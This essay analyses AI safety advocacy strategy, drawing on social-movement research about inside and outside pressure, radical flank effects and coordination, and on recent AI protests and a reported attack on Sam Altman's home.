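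Bricmont's remark is weak evidence for all this. A politician who doesn't want to act can blame a lack of public support, and PauseAI was raising money when it told the story. PauseAI also concedes that governments agreed on a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind them, which it explains by saying that companies and states have much stronger reasons to continue with AI. That is plausible, but it shows a need for outside pressure only when powerful interests oppose a measure. Outside pressure may be unnecessary in other cases. For example, CeSIA could press for a question about whistleblowers in an OECD questionnaire without public backing.

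### Moderates, radicals and good judgement

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks outside work has a disadvantage, because working as a "moderate" makes it easier to form accurate beliefs. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris (2025) describes moderates as people like him, who look for cheap safety measures that AI companies could adopt and try to get the companies to spend a bit more on them. He contrasts them with "radicals", such as PauseAI and MIRI, who campaign for costly restrictions on AI.

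His main reason is the audience. Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff who know a lot about AI. If he bluffs, they notice and think less of him. They attack particular steps in his arguments, and he often expects to learn something from them. He also makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. Radicals mostly address politicians and members of the public who know little about the subject and whose attention they first have to catch. Confidence and slogans work better with that audience. Radicals also rarely see specific results, so people who only pretend to agree can fool them more easily. Shlegeris thinks the effect is "pretty big" and that many radical campaigners have become sloppy thinkers.

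He is nonetheless excited about many radical projects, and attributes part of his difference from the radicals to specialisation. He works with companies from outside, and thinks working inside one carries its own substantial risks to a person's judgement. He also does not claim that having better conditions for thinking proves the moderates right about strategy.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates select for beliefs that sound reasonable. He cited forecasts from Open Philanthropy's circle a few years earlier, which put the median date for human-level AI around 2050 and the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent. He argued that people held such views partly because it kept them welcome in polite company, while those who disagreed got called extremists. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs, while Shlegeris had defended moderate strategies. Someone who thinks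 catastrophe is likely can still ask for safeguards that take little effort to adopt.

Activists also disputed the description of their work. A PauseAI volunteer pointed to a campaign about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken. The campaign's organisers had thought about how the company's staff would feel. Another critic argued that friendship with company employees makes it harder to see them as doing harm, and that regulators come to side with the industries they supervise in the same way. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI wrote that big changes in companies depend far more on internal coalitions than on technical detail, so even a perfectly informed moderate might misjudge what will get a company to change.

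Both sides are generalising from people they know, and neither has measured anyone's accuracy. Shlegeris looks for measures so cheap that a company might adopt them with little or no pressure, which means inside work can sometimes succeed alone when it asks for little. But how much a company will spend on safety may still depend on what outsiders threaten. If radicals and moderates tend to make different mistakes, a movement with both can correct more of them, provided the two groups keep talking and take each other's objections seriously.

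### Why the same people can seldom do both jobs

Even if the two kinds of work complement each other, doing one often prevents a person from doing the other. Most civil servants have to stay politically neutral, so an official who finds a bill too weak can't lead a march against it. Company staff owe their employers confidentiality and may lose their influence, or their jobs, if they criticise the company in public. Campaigners can speak freely but find it harder to get a hearing. The PauseAI volunteer who answered Shlegeris said that, of the benefits of moderate work, real two-way conversation with staff at frontier AI companies was the hardest to get as an activist.

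People can move between inside work and outside pressure, but often in only one direction. A researcher who resigns from an AI company in protest gains unusual credibility with the public but loses their place in the company's meetings, and can't easily return and resign in protest again.

PauseAI uses a scheme by Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements, to divide advocacy into four roles. Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Reformers brief politicians and draft policy, and PauseAI places ControlAI and MIRI in this group. Change agents, PauseAI's own role, organise citizens into a force that politicians notice. Rebels confront institutions directly. PauseAI doesn't want to be mistaken for a rebel group, because it would then lose the respectability it needs to recruit ordinary voters. It calls the scheme a practitioner's rule of thumb, which is fair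 because the scheme describes a division of labour but doesn't show that movements fail when a role is missing.

The activists studied in *Niche Activism* (Levitsky, 2007) took a similar view of their organisations. Each group became good at one form of activity, which activists regarded as a necessary but insufficient part of a common effort. Levitsky argues that this specialisation helped to create a shared identity. However, the study shows what activists believed about their movement, which they could have believed whether or not its parts actually helped each other.

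### Studies of diversity in American movements

Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, studied 292 national black organisations in the United States between 1955 and 1988. They used a directory that recorded what each organisation wanted and what it did, with 23 kinds of goal and 51 kinds of tactic, from lobbying and lawsuits to boycotts and marches. For each year they calculated a diversity index:

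S = 1 − Σpᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of organisations in category i, and S is the probability that two organisations picked at random fall into different categories. If half of a movement's organisations lobby and half protest, S is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. If 90 percent lobby and 10 percent protest, S is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.18.

Olzak and Ryo then tested whether the diversity of goals and tactics in one year predicted two outcomes in the next: the number of civil rights protests reported in the *New York Times*, and the budget of the US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal agency that investigates complaints and assesses civil rights laws. They controlled for the number of organisations, the president's party, charitable funding, white mob attacks on black people and other factors. More diverse goals predicted only more protests, and more diverse tactics predicted only a larger budget.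 They argue that new goals attract new kinds of members, while policymakers respond more to a wide range of activities, including conventional ones such as lobbying.

The budget result comes from only 32 yearly observations, and the fullest model has 11 predictors. The index of tactical diversity varied very little, staying between roughly 0.94 and 0.97 over the whole period. The 51 tactics included job placement and adult education, so a rise in the index does not necessarily mean that more groups were protesting while others lobbied. One agency's budget is also a narrow measure of success for a movement that wanted to end segregation.

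Olzak and Ryo also found that new organisations made the movement's tactics more diverse until there were about 108 organisations, after which additional ones made tactics less diverse. For goals, the turning point was 127. They attribute the decline to competition, which slows the creation of new groups and the search for new ideas. The AI safety movement may not reach a turning point at the same size, but the result fits Leicht's complaint that many organisations can end up doing much the same thing.

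Erik Johnson has found a similar pattern among environmental groups. In *Environmental Movements*, he describes a dataset of 862 national organisations in the United States between 1965 and 2003. In a 2008 paper, he found that a larger movement was associated with more congressional hearings on the environment, which are much easier to get than changes in the law, but had no significant direct effect on the passage of laws. Diversity of issues and tactics, such as lobbying alongside direct action, was associated with both more hearings and more laws.

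Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2010), in *Movement organizations, synergistic tactics and environmental public policy*, later tested for the multiplying effect itself, covering the years from 1961 to 1990. All types of movement activity were associated with more hearings, and the growth of national organisations mattered most. For laws, they found evidence of direct influence only when protest and institutional activity (work through official channels, such as lobbying and testifying to Congress) were both high, as complementarity predicts.

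*Where and How Do Movements Matter?* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2006), the earlier working version, traces the idea to Kenneth Andrews's 2001 study of the Mississippi civil rights movement. Andrews had proposed that neither disruptive protest nor routine access is enough, but had not measured the two activities directly. The working version found the combined effect on laws but no significant combined effect on hearings. It also found that protest was associated with more laws when the political climate was hostile to the movement, which doesn't fit the strict claim that outside pressure always fails alone.

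*Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation*, which studies the same movement and also covers 1961 to 1990, reports no direct effect of protest on the passage of laws, although protest through institutional channels increased the rate of hearings. Protest may do nothing to help pass laws, or it may help only in combination with lobbying, an effect researchers can miss when they look at protest by itself. *Friends or Foes* tracked more than 12,000 environmental bills in Congress from 1973 to 1996. Bills did better when their sponsors had environmental voting records near the middle of Congress, so a movement that relies on its most devoted legislators may be choosing less effective sponsors.

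### Comparisons from Britain and Europe

Laybourn-Langton, Quilter-Pinner and Treloar (2021), in *Making Change*, a report for the British think tank IPPR, compared four recent UK movements: LGBTQ+ rights, race equality, climate action and health inequality. They interviewed 30 leaders, researchers, campaigners and practitioners, reviewed earlier research and held a workshop. They concluded that effective movements have breadth (different kinds of groups), depth (enough money and skill) and connections between the groups.

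Their clearest example of inside and outside work together is the British campaign for gay rights in the 1990s. OutRage! took direct action while Stonewall lobbied Parliament. The two groups were often hostile to each other, but their members met at community events and had some trust in one another, and the confrontations gave cover to the lobbyists. The share of British survey respondents who thought homosexuality was always or mostly wrong fell from about 70 percent in the mid-1980s to fewer than 30 percent thirty years later. By contrast, the health inequality movement had plenty of academics and service providers but few rebels or organisers. It produced a great deal of evidence but didn't make the social causes of ill health a foundation of national policy.

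This comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth. Health inequality has many causes and no simple remedy, and Laybourn-Langton and colleagues themselves say that movements win more easily when their issue is simple. They also warn that hostility between rebels and reformers can drive innovation in one movement and split another. They cite research in which public opinion usually changed before policy, though in a minority of cases policy changed first. So insiders who win a reform early may help outsiders change people's minds, and outsiders who change minds may help insiders win reforms.

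Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from British abolitionism. According to Transformer, a small group that included former slaves, members of Parliament, lawyers and religious leaders combined a campaign aimed at lawmakers with growing popular support. They won a ban on the slave trade, which was deeply embedded in the economy, though it took about three more decades to abolish slavery itself. The two kinds of work went on together for the 20 years before the ban, so we can't tell from this case what either would have achieved alone.

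European resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops moved much faster. Activists, including Green politicians, began trying to persuade policymakers to regulate the technology in the 1980s, when most of the public had never heard of it. Europe had essentially no rules on GM crops until 1990. The crops arrived in 1996, around the same time as alarm over mad cow disease, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in early 1997. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Several countries banned crops that the EU had approved, and campaigners pressed supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their products. In June 1999, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which led to an unofficial European moratorium. By 2018, European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares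 of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The sequence fits fairly well with the idea that inside work and outside pressure need each other. Trying to persuade policymakers achieved little while the public was indifferent, but once voters objected, Green and Christian Democrat politicians in several governments could act for them. The protests were often small. In one, activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters. But the same activists might have gone on being ignored without mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep, neither of which had any logical connection to GM food.

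The GM case also differs from AI in ways that matter for a pause. A few national governments could block GM crops across the EU, whereas a lasting halt to frontier AI would probably need a treaty between rivals. GM food offered shoppers little, but many people use AI every day. A 2023 research project on the GM protests, whose author had taken part in AI protests, surveyed six historians and found that AI campaigners had considerable public sympathy but few political allies. The author therefore judged a pause unlikely in the short run. On the multiplying model, such a movement would gain most from winning over more insiders, the opposite of Elmore's advice that year. But Elmore was counting safety advocates with access to institutions, while the GM researcher was counting politicians willing to support a pause.

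### What the correlations can support

None of these studies assigned diversity to some movements and withheld it from others, so something else could have produced both the diversity and the success. When the public starts to care about pollution, new groups form, protests grow and Congress passes laws, even if the groups have no effect on the legislation. Success can also produce diversity, because people with new ideas join a cause that seems to be winning. Measuring diversity a year before the outcome, as Olzak and Ryo did, reduces this problem but can't remove it when public moods last for a decade. They also found that protest in one year predicted more diverse goals and tactics in the next, so influence probably runs in both directions.

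The researchers controlled for the size of the movement, so the results can't be explained just by large movements being both more successful and more varied. If variety usually wrecked movements, more diverse tactics should have gone with worse outcomes, and in these studies they didn't. The 2010 result deserves more weight than the rest because Johnson and colleagues were testing an earlier researcher's prediction and also controlled for public opinion and the political climate. But it covers only the American environmental movement, in decades when environmental protection had unusual support from both parties.

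These findings modestly support the weaker form of complementarity, in which lobbying and protest lead to more law-making together than apart. They aren't good evidence that each fails alone. They are also of little use for judging how confrontational the outside pressure should be, a question better suited to experiments on the radical flank effect.

### Whether diversity needs a shared goal

Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement's patchwork of groups works because they agree on one overall goal, to slow and reverse global heating. People with complaints about AI have no such goal in common. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Waging Nonviolence article from Social Change Lab, lists screenwriters who struck over AI scripts, Google staff who walked out over a military contract, and activists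 who fought facial recognition after police arrested the wrong man. It describes these protests as separate and local. Rogers wonders whether such groups could ever agree on a single goal, but thinks they might if they met regularly.

Agreement would matter because pressure helps an insider only if the insider's proposal would relieve it. When residents protest against a data centre, their representative can satisfy them by moving the building, which does nothing for an adviser with a draft law on testing AI models. But the people applying the pressure don't have to share the insider's goal fully, as long as they would count the proposal as at least a partial win. For example, environmentalists, consumer groups, religious groups and farmers opposed GM crops for different reasons, and a ban suited all of them.

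The civil rights data also count against a strict reading of Rogers's condition. The 23 goals in the study by Olzak and Ryo included both integration into American society and self-determination, which conflict. Yet greater diversity of goals in a given year led to more protest and had no clear effect on the commission's budget. Most of the organisations shared a broad aim of improving the position of black Americans, however, so the result doesn't show that a movement can do without any common purpose.

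By that standard, the AI safety movement, in the narrow sense, meets the condition better than the wider group of AI's critics. Its members all want to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree about what counts as progress. Suppose a campaign for a pause frightens a government, and an adviser then offers ministers a law that makes AI companies report accidents. The adviser sees the law as a first step that the campaign made possible, while some of the campaigners see it as an easy way for ministers to appear to have acted. If ministers then drop the subject, the adviser has used up the campaign's pressure to get a reporting rule, and the campaigners have to rebuild that pressure.

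## Whether radical groups help or harm moderate ones

A radical group can change what people think of the moderates who share its cause. Someone who has just read about activists smashing windows may find a group that lobbies Parliament more reasonable by comparison, or may come to distrust everyone who campaigns on the subject. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. It is positive if the radicals increase support for the moderates and negative if they reduce it. The effect can be positive even if the radicals make themselves very unpopular.

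Researchers have proposed several ways that radical groups could help or harm moderate ones. Moderates can seem more reasonable when people compare them with someone more extreme. Disruption can also put a subject in the news and lead some people who had never thought about it to look for a group they can support. But radicals can harm moderates through guilt by association, when people who dislike the radicals come to dislike anyone who seems connected with them. All of these can happen at once to different people, so the average effect can be near zero even if many people react strongly.

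Radicals can also give moderates bargaining power, because a company or government may settle with the moderates to end the radicals' disruption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blockades cost an AI company $5 million a year and that letting outsiders test its models would cost $2 million. The company can expect to save money by agreeing to the tests if doing so has more than a 40 percent chance of ending the blockades. But that chance is close to zero if the radicals want the company closed and would continue the blockades regardless of testing. The moderates then gain little leverage, unless the concession would draw recruits away from the radicals.

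### Haines and the funding of civil rights groups

Herbert Haines, an American sociologist, coined the term "radical flank effect" in a 1984 study of who paid for the civil rights movement. Many people believed that black militancy in the 1960s had caused a white backlash that hurt the whole movement. If so, outsiders would have given less to the moderate organisations as other groups became more militant. Haines expanded the study into a 1988 book, which Morgan reviewed in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990).

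Haines collected figures on the income that seven organisations received from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government between 1952 and 1970. He ranked the organisations from the most moderate, the National Urban League, to the most radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). The moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957 onwards, and the movement's total income rose dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, the two most radical groups, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, generally received less. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He also thought the threat of radicalism had helped the moderates win the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, since Congress met their old demands when many black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods.

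The evidence is much weaker than its later fame suggests. As Morgan points out, 46 percent of the income figures are estimated or missing. The Black Panthers and the Black Muslims are very important to Haines's argument about legislation, yet neither is among the seven organisations in the funding data. There is also no comparison with a civil rights movement that had no radicals. Television pictures of police attacking peaceful marchers could have both raised donations to moderates and made young activists more militant. Martin Luther King's organisation, which was strictly non-violent, is in the radical half of the scale, so the funding data are better evidence about peaceful disruption than about violence.

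### Radical tactics and radical demands

Experiments can test cause and effect because researchers randomly assign who reads about radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants first read one of four descriptions of an activist group, which combined a moderate or radical demand with moderate or radical tactics. They then read about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone.

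In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either to make farms more humane or to end all use of animals for food. It either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. In the version with radical tactics, it damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

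Radical tactics by the first group increased support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations; two people picked at random would usually differ by far more. In the animal experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by about one point, roughly four times the moderate group's gain.

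Radical demands did much less. They made people identify slightly more with the moderate group in the animal experiment, but had no clear effect on support for it in either. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements. The averages for the four versions add something that matters for AI:

| Experiment | First group's demand | Support for moderates if first group is peaceful | Support for moderates if first group uses radical tactics |
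|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | Moderate | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| Animal rights | Radical | 5.12 | 5.17 |
| Climate | Moderate | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Climate | Radical | 70.2 | 72.8 |

In both experiments, the moderates gained most when the radicals combined extreme tactics with a modest demand. When the demand was radical, extreme tactics helped the moderates less, and hardly at all in the animal experiment. These differences were not statistically significant in either experiment, so they could be due to chance. But they don't support the idea that moderates gain most from a group that pursues the most drastic policy with the most drastic tactics.

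Participants saw the moderate group as less radical after reading about extreme tactics, and people who saw it that way tended to identify with it and support it. This fits the contrast mechanism. However, Simpson and colleagues measured those perceptions and did not vary them, so people may have identified with the group because they supported it. The researchers also say that their method favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes, whereas newspaper readers may hear about a blockade months before they hear about a lobbying group, and by then remember only that campaigners on this subject cause trouble. Participants also did not hear opponents claim that the two groups were really one.

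### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

A British survey measured opinion under more realistic conditions. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, which wanted an end to new oil and gas projects, climbed gantries over the M25 motorway around London and stopped traffic for much of a week. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov question 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

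People usually quote that rise of 2.6 percentage points, but it is the weaker part of the evidence. COP27, a United Nations climate summit, took place at the same time, and the researchers accept that it could have raised support for Friends of the Earth. They rely instead on a comparison between individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more between the surveys also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, though the link was modest. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point went with about 0.09 points more support. If these figures are on the survey's own scales, the link explains about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

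Even this link might have another cause, since a person who began following climate news because of the summit would have come across both organisations. Social Change Lab replies that such a person should also have become more supportive of climate policies, but that growing awareness of Just Stop Oil wasn't associated with more support. This is a reasonable answer, though it makes the result much less encouraging. If anything, greater awareness of the protesters went with slightly less support for climate policies, although that could easily be chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation, as people who already identified with Friends of the Earth seemed to become more favourable to the policies and people who didn't seemed to become less so.

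Ostarek and colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), from a funder of disruptive protest, gives the study's main result as a rise in support from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. In Social Change Lab's first account, those figures are the share of people who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, which is a slightly different measure. One of the researchers later wrote in the *Big Issue* that awareness of a protest "made people more likely" to support the moderate group. The data are consistent with that claim, but a survey of this kind can't rule out every other explanation.

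### Experiments that found less

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two different results. In a British experiment, 485 people read an invented news article about two student groups that objected to a university serving less green food. In the versions relevant here, the larger group, PlanetVeg, was peaceful. When the smaller group was violent, support for PlanetVeg rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale. This increase was half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect in the earlier experiments.

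Their American experiment, with 455 people, concerned a local campaign against fracking, a way of extracting oil and gas. The presence of violent activists raised support for the peaceful group by only 0.16 standard deviations, a difference that could well be due to chance. The violent group got clearly less support when the other group was peaceful than when both were violent. People who already sympathised with environmental causes favoured the peaceful group more when they could compare it with a violent one, but unsympathetic people did not.

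In December 2025 Kane, a Stanford researcher, tried to repeat the British result with 127 Americans, using the same story about student groups. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) found an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The margin of error runs from about −0.3 to 0.4, so the result is compatible with the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found, but it makes an effect of 0.50 look unlikely, at least among Americans.

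A much larger experiment is harder to reconcile with a positive effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation* reports a test on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance, which stops them from choosing the most flattering analysis later. Participants in four groups each read about one action, either a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and a fifth group served as a control. The more extreme the action, the less people supported the activists, wanted to join the climate movement or favoured policies such as a carbon tax. A more moderate climate group gained no support. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had some 1,600 people, and the experiment would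 very probably have detected an effect as large as the one Simpson and colleagues reported.

Researchers agree much more about how radical tactics affect the people who use them. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments on causes including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protests made people identify less with the cause in every experiment. An Australian experiment with 13,301 people, *An experimental study of support for protest causes and tactics*, compared environmental protests with those of anti-lockdown and "sovereign citizen" groups. People opposed disruptive or violent protests more than peaceful ones, whatever the cause.

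It is less clear whether the damage spreads to the cause as a whole. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists involved, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider climate movement. Simpson and colleagues found no harm to broader support for climate policy either. The French experiment did find harm, and it deserves more weight because of its size. *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* reports that in Germany, blockades and attacks on works of art reduced sympathy and support for the movement mostly among left-leaning people, since people on the right had little support to withdraw. Peaceful demonstrations increased both sympathy and support.

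Together, the studies suggest that radical tactics help moderate groups slightly or not at all, and make the radicals themselves considerably less popular. Some well-known studies did find a benefit to moderates, but the largest test found none, and the most dramatic result failed its first replication.

### Money and attitudes compared with laws

In all of these experiments, people read a short text and then immediately said whether they liked a group, felt similar to its members or would join a protest. Higher ratings may never lead to a donation, a vote or a letter. Haines counted actual donations, but a well-funded organisation can still fail. None of the experiments could show whether a legislator changed a vote or a frightened company settled with the moderates.

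In a 2015 study, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that had very large aims, such as removing a government or ending an occupation. They found that having an armed group fighting for the same cause at the same time had no general effect on whether a campaign succeeded. They did find signs of indirect harm, since campaigns alongside armed groups attracted fewer participants, and campaigns with fewer participants succeeded less often. In their case studies, violence seemed to hurt the Burmese uprising of 1988, but had both good and bad effects in the last decade of the struggle against apartheid.

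Evidence from democracies may be more useful to AI safety campaigners, who are not trying to overthrow a dictatorship. The studies that Dasch and colleagues review had mixed results. Violent protests in the United States in the 1960s moved public debate from civil rights towards social control, and more white people voted Republican. Green parties lost votes near places where environmentalists had committed sabotage. But after the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, conservatives who lived near a mixture of peaceful and violent protest supported the protesters' main policy goals more than would otherwise be expected.

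Researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. The same riot could make voters angrier at a movement and make a mayor more willing to negotiate with its moderates. The bargaining-threat argument depends on the effect on the mayor, which surveys of the public can't detect. The environmental studies by Johnson and colleagues looked at laws rather than public opinion, and found some benefit when protest and lobbying were both strong. But they compared years with more and less protest, and most of that protest was much milder than a firebombing.

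### Hunger strikes and the threat at OpenAI

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. He fasted for several weeks and wanted the company to stop developing more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet made a more limited request when they fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office. They wanted Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too.

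A hunger strike doesn't fit the experiments well. Feinberg and colleagues defined extreme protest as action that is harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, but a person who sits on a pavement without eating harms only themselves and isn't highly disruptive. A hunger strike might arouse sympathy or make the cause look unhinged, and studies of motorway blockades don't help much to predict which. The London strike did at least pair an unusual tactic with a conditional demand, the combination that helped moderates most in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues.

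Police have arrested some members of Stop AI for blockading OpenAI's offices. These blockades are closer to what researchers have tested. In the French experiment, occupying an office building was one of the milder actions, and participants liked the activists less when their actions were more extreme.

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices because it had learned that a man formerly associated with Stop AI might want to harm its staff. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member who wouldn't give him access to the group's money, and had renounced non-violence. Members feared he might get a weapon. The group expelled him, told the police and warned people at AI companies.

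Stop AI's response was about as clear as a radical group's could be, and it may have protected people. The case also shows a limit of the research, because experiments assign each group a fixed set of tactics that every member is assumed to follow. A real group that practises civil disobedience attracts people who are willing to break the law and who may believe that everyone is about to die, and its leaders can't be sure that all of them will stop at blocking a door.

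### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn it down, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Authorities say that he intended to kill Altman and had written about "our impending extinction". Prosecutors allege that he carried a list of names and addresses of AI executives.

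His lawyers dispute much of this. They said he was having an acute mental health crisis, and one of them called the case "a property crime at best" because nobody was hurt (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which include attempted murder and attempted arson and carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison (Newsday, 2026). He also faces federal charges over the device and the damage. In June, the San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

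At a hearing on 8 July, a judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment in place of prosecution, but that his lawyers were not then asking for it. One of them said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now getting treatment. No court had yet decided whether the allegations were true.

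An attack like this violates the rules of both PauseAI and Stop AI. It also barely fits Simpson and colleagues' definition of a radical flank as a separate activist group within a movement. The public can compare such a group with the moderates because it has a name, a spokesperson and a demand. With a lone attacker, people know mainly what he did and what he feared, and many peaceful campaigners share his fears.

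Some of the coverage made that connection at once. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called him an "AI doomer" in its headline, using a common nickname for anyone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The nickname also fits many researchers and lobbyists who have never broken a law. Guilt by association could start this way, but a headline isn't evidence that readers blamed the wider group.

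No published poll or experiment appears to have measured how the hunger strikes, the threat, the attack or any other AI protest changed support for AI safety groups. Claims that the attack set the movement back, or that hunger strikers have made lobbyists look reasonable, are guesses based on other movements.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Social Change Lab suspects that the positive effect works best in large movements where the public can easily tell the factions apart. About 92 percent of respondents to its second survey said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Few voters could name a moderate AI safety organisation, let alone explain how it differs from Stop AI. Someone put off by a blockade of OpenAI may therefore have no moderate group in mind to turn to.

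Moderate groups don't have to be well known to benefit from the contrast with radical ones. The moderate groups in the experiments were invented, so none of the participants had heard of them, and some still benefited. But the researchers made sure that every participant read about the moderates, whereas newspaper reports on a protest don't usually describe an organisation that writes memos for civil servants. A small movement might get the contrast effect if its moderates spoke to reporters soon after a protest. Groups that work quietly would miss it and could still be harmed by the association.

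The moderates' own beliefs are a bigger difference. Friends of the Earth warns of serious harm from climate change, but a typical moderate in AI safety may believe that AI could kill everyone, while asking for an incident-reporting rule. The experiments varied tactics and demands but not the moderates' message, so they don't show what happens when moderates and radicals describe the danger in the same words. Moderates might still look reasonable by contrast, because people seem to judge groups mostly by their actions, and a lobbyist who fears extinction but only sends letters might seem admirably calm. Or people might conclude that the belief itself is dangerous, and calm behaviour would then reassure them less. This reaction seems more likely after an attempted killing than after a sit-in.

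Given public opinion on AI, radical groups could either help or harm moderate ones. Most Americans in the 2023 poll that Elmore cited were worried about extinction from AI, so the movement has many potential sympathisers. In the fracking experiment, sympathisers were the people who responded more favourably to peaceful activists when they were contrasted with radical ones. But the German research suggests that sympathisers are also the people whom confrontation drives away. Most people support the cause only vaguely and few think about it, so it could lose a lot of support.

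AI safety moderates are also unusually dependent on small audiences. An adviser who needs the trust of three or four officials gains little if 3 percent more of the public approves of advisers. If one of those officials worries that a meeting would look bad after a firebombing, the adviser is harmed in a way no public survey would record. But an official could just as well prefer to be seen with a respectable group while angrier people protest outside. Nobody has tested either reaction. Governments may also respond to violence with surveillance or prosecutions that affect peaceful groups, a risk that measures of public attitudes don't capture. Social Change Lab cites earlier research on other movements that found increased repression of this kind.

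A fairly cheap experiment could settle some of this. Researchers could describe to participants an AI group that marches, fasts or blockades an office, and then a moderate group that asks for incident reports. They could vary whether the moderates mention extinction, wait a week between the two descriptions for some participants, and ask about support for particular laws as well as for the groups. They would need a different method, such as interviews with legislators' staff, to learn about the bargaining threat.

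Moderates can influence how closely people associate them with radicals. Simpson and colleagues expect a moderate group to gain more from the contrast if it publicly separates itself from radicals, although they didn't test this. Deciding whether to do so is easy after a violent attack, because a peaceful group loses nothing worth keeping by condemning it. When a radical goes on hunger strike or blocks a door, moderates have to weigh a possible gain in reputation against a public quarrel with people who share their aim and have broken no promise to them.

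## The costs of acting without coordination

A researcher can publish a proposal, a lobbyist can attack a bill, and a campaigner can say something reckless on a podcast, all without permission from the rest of the AI safety movement. The movement could hardly pursue many strategies otherwise, but this independence also causes problems. Groups duplicate each other's work and ask the same lawmaker for incompatible things. Promising proposals stall because each group leaves them for another to carry forward. One group's actions can also harm others that had no say in them.

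### Duplicated work

In November 2026, three projects asked the public to take the danger from AI more seriously and to tell other people about it. The first was Wiblin's list of actions for people who can't change jobs. The second was MIRI's advertising campaign, which included a film meant for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. The third was Firebell, a membership group being planned by Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts. *Memo* (Grace, 2026) proposes that members endorse a statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, then "make noise" by recruiting friends, writing to politicians or ringing bells outside AI companies.

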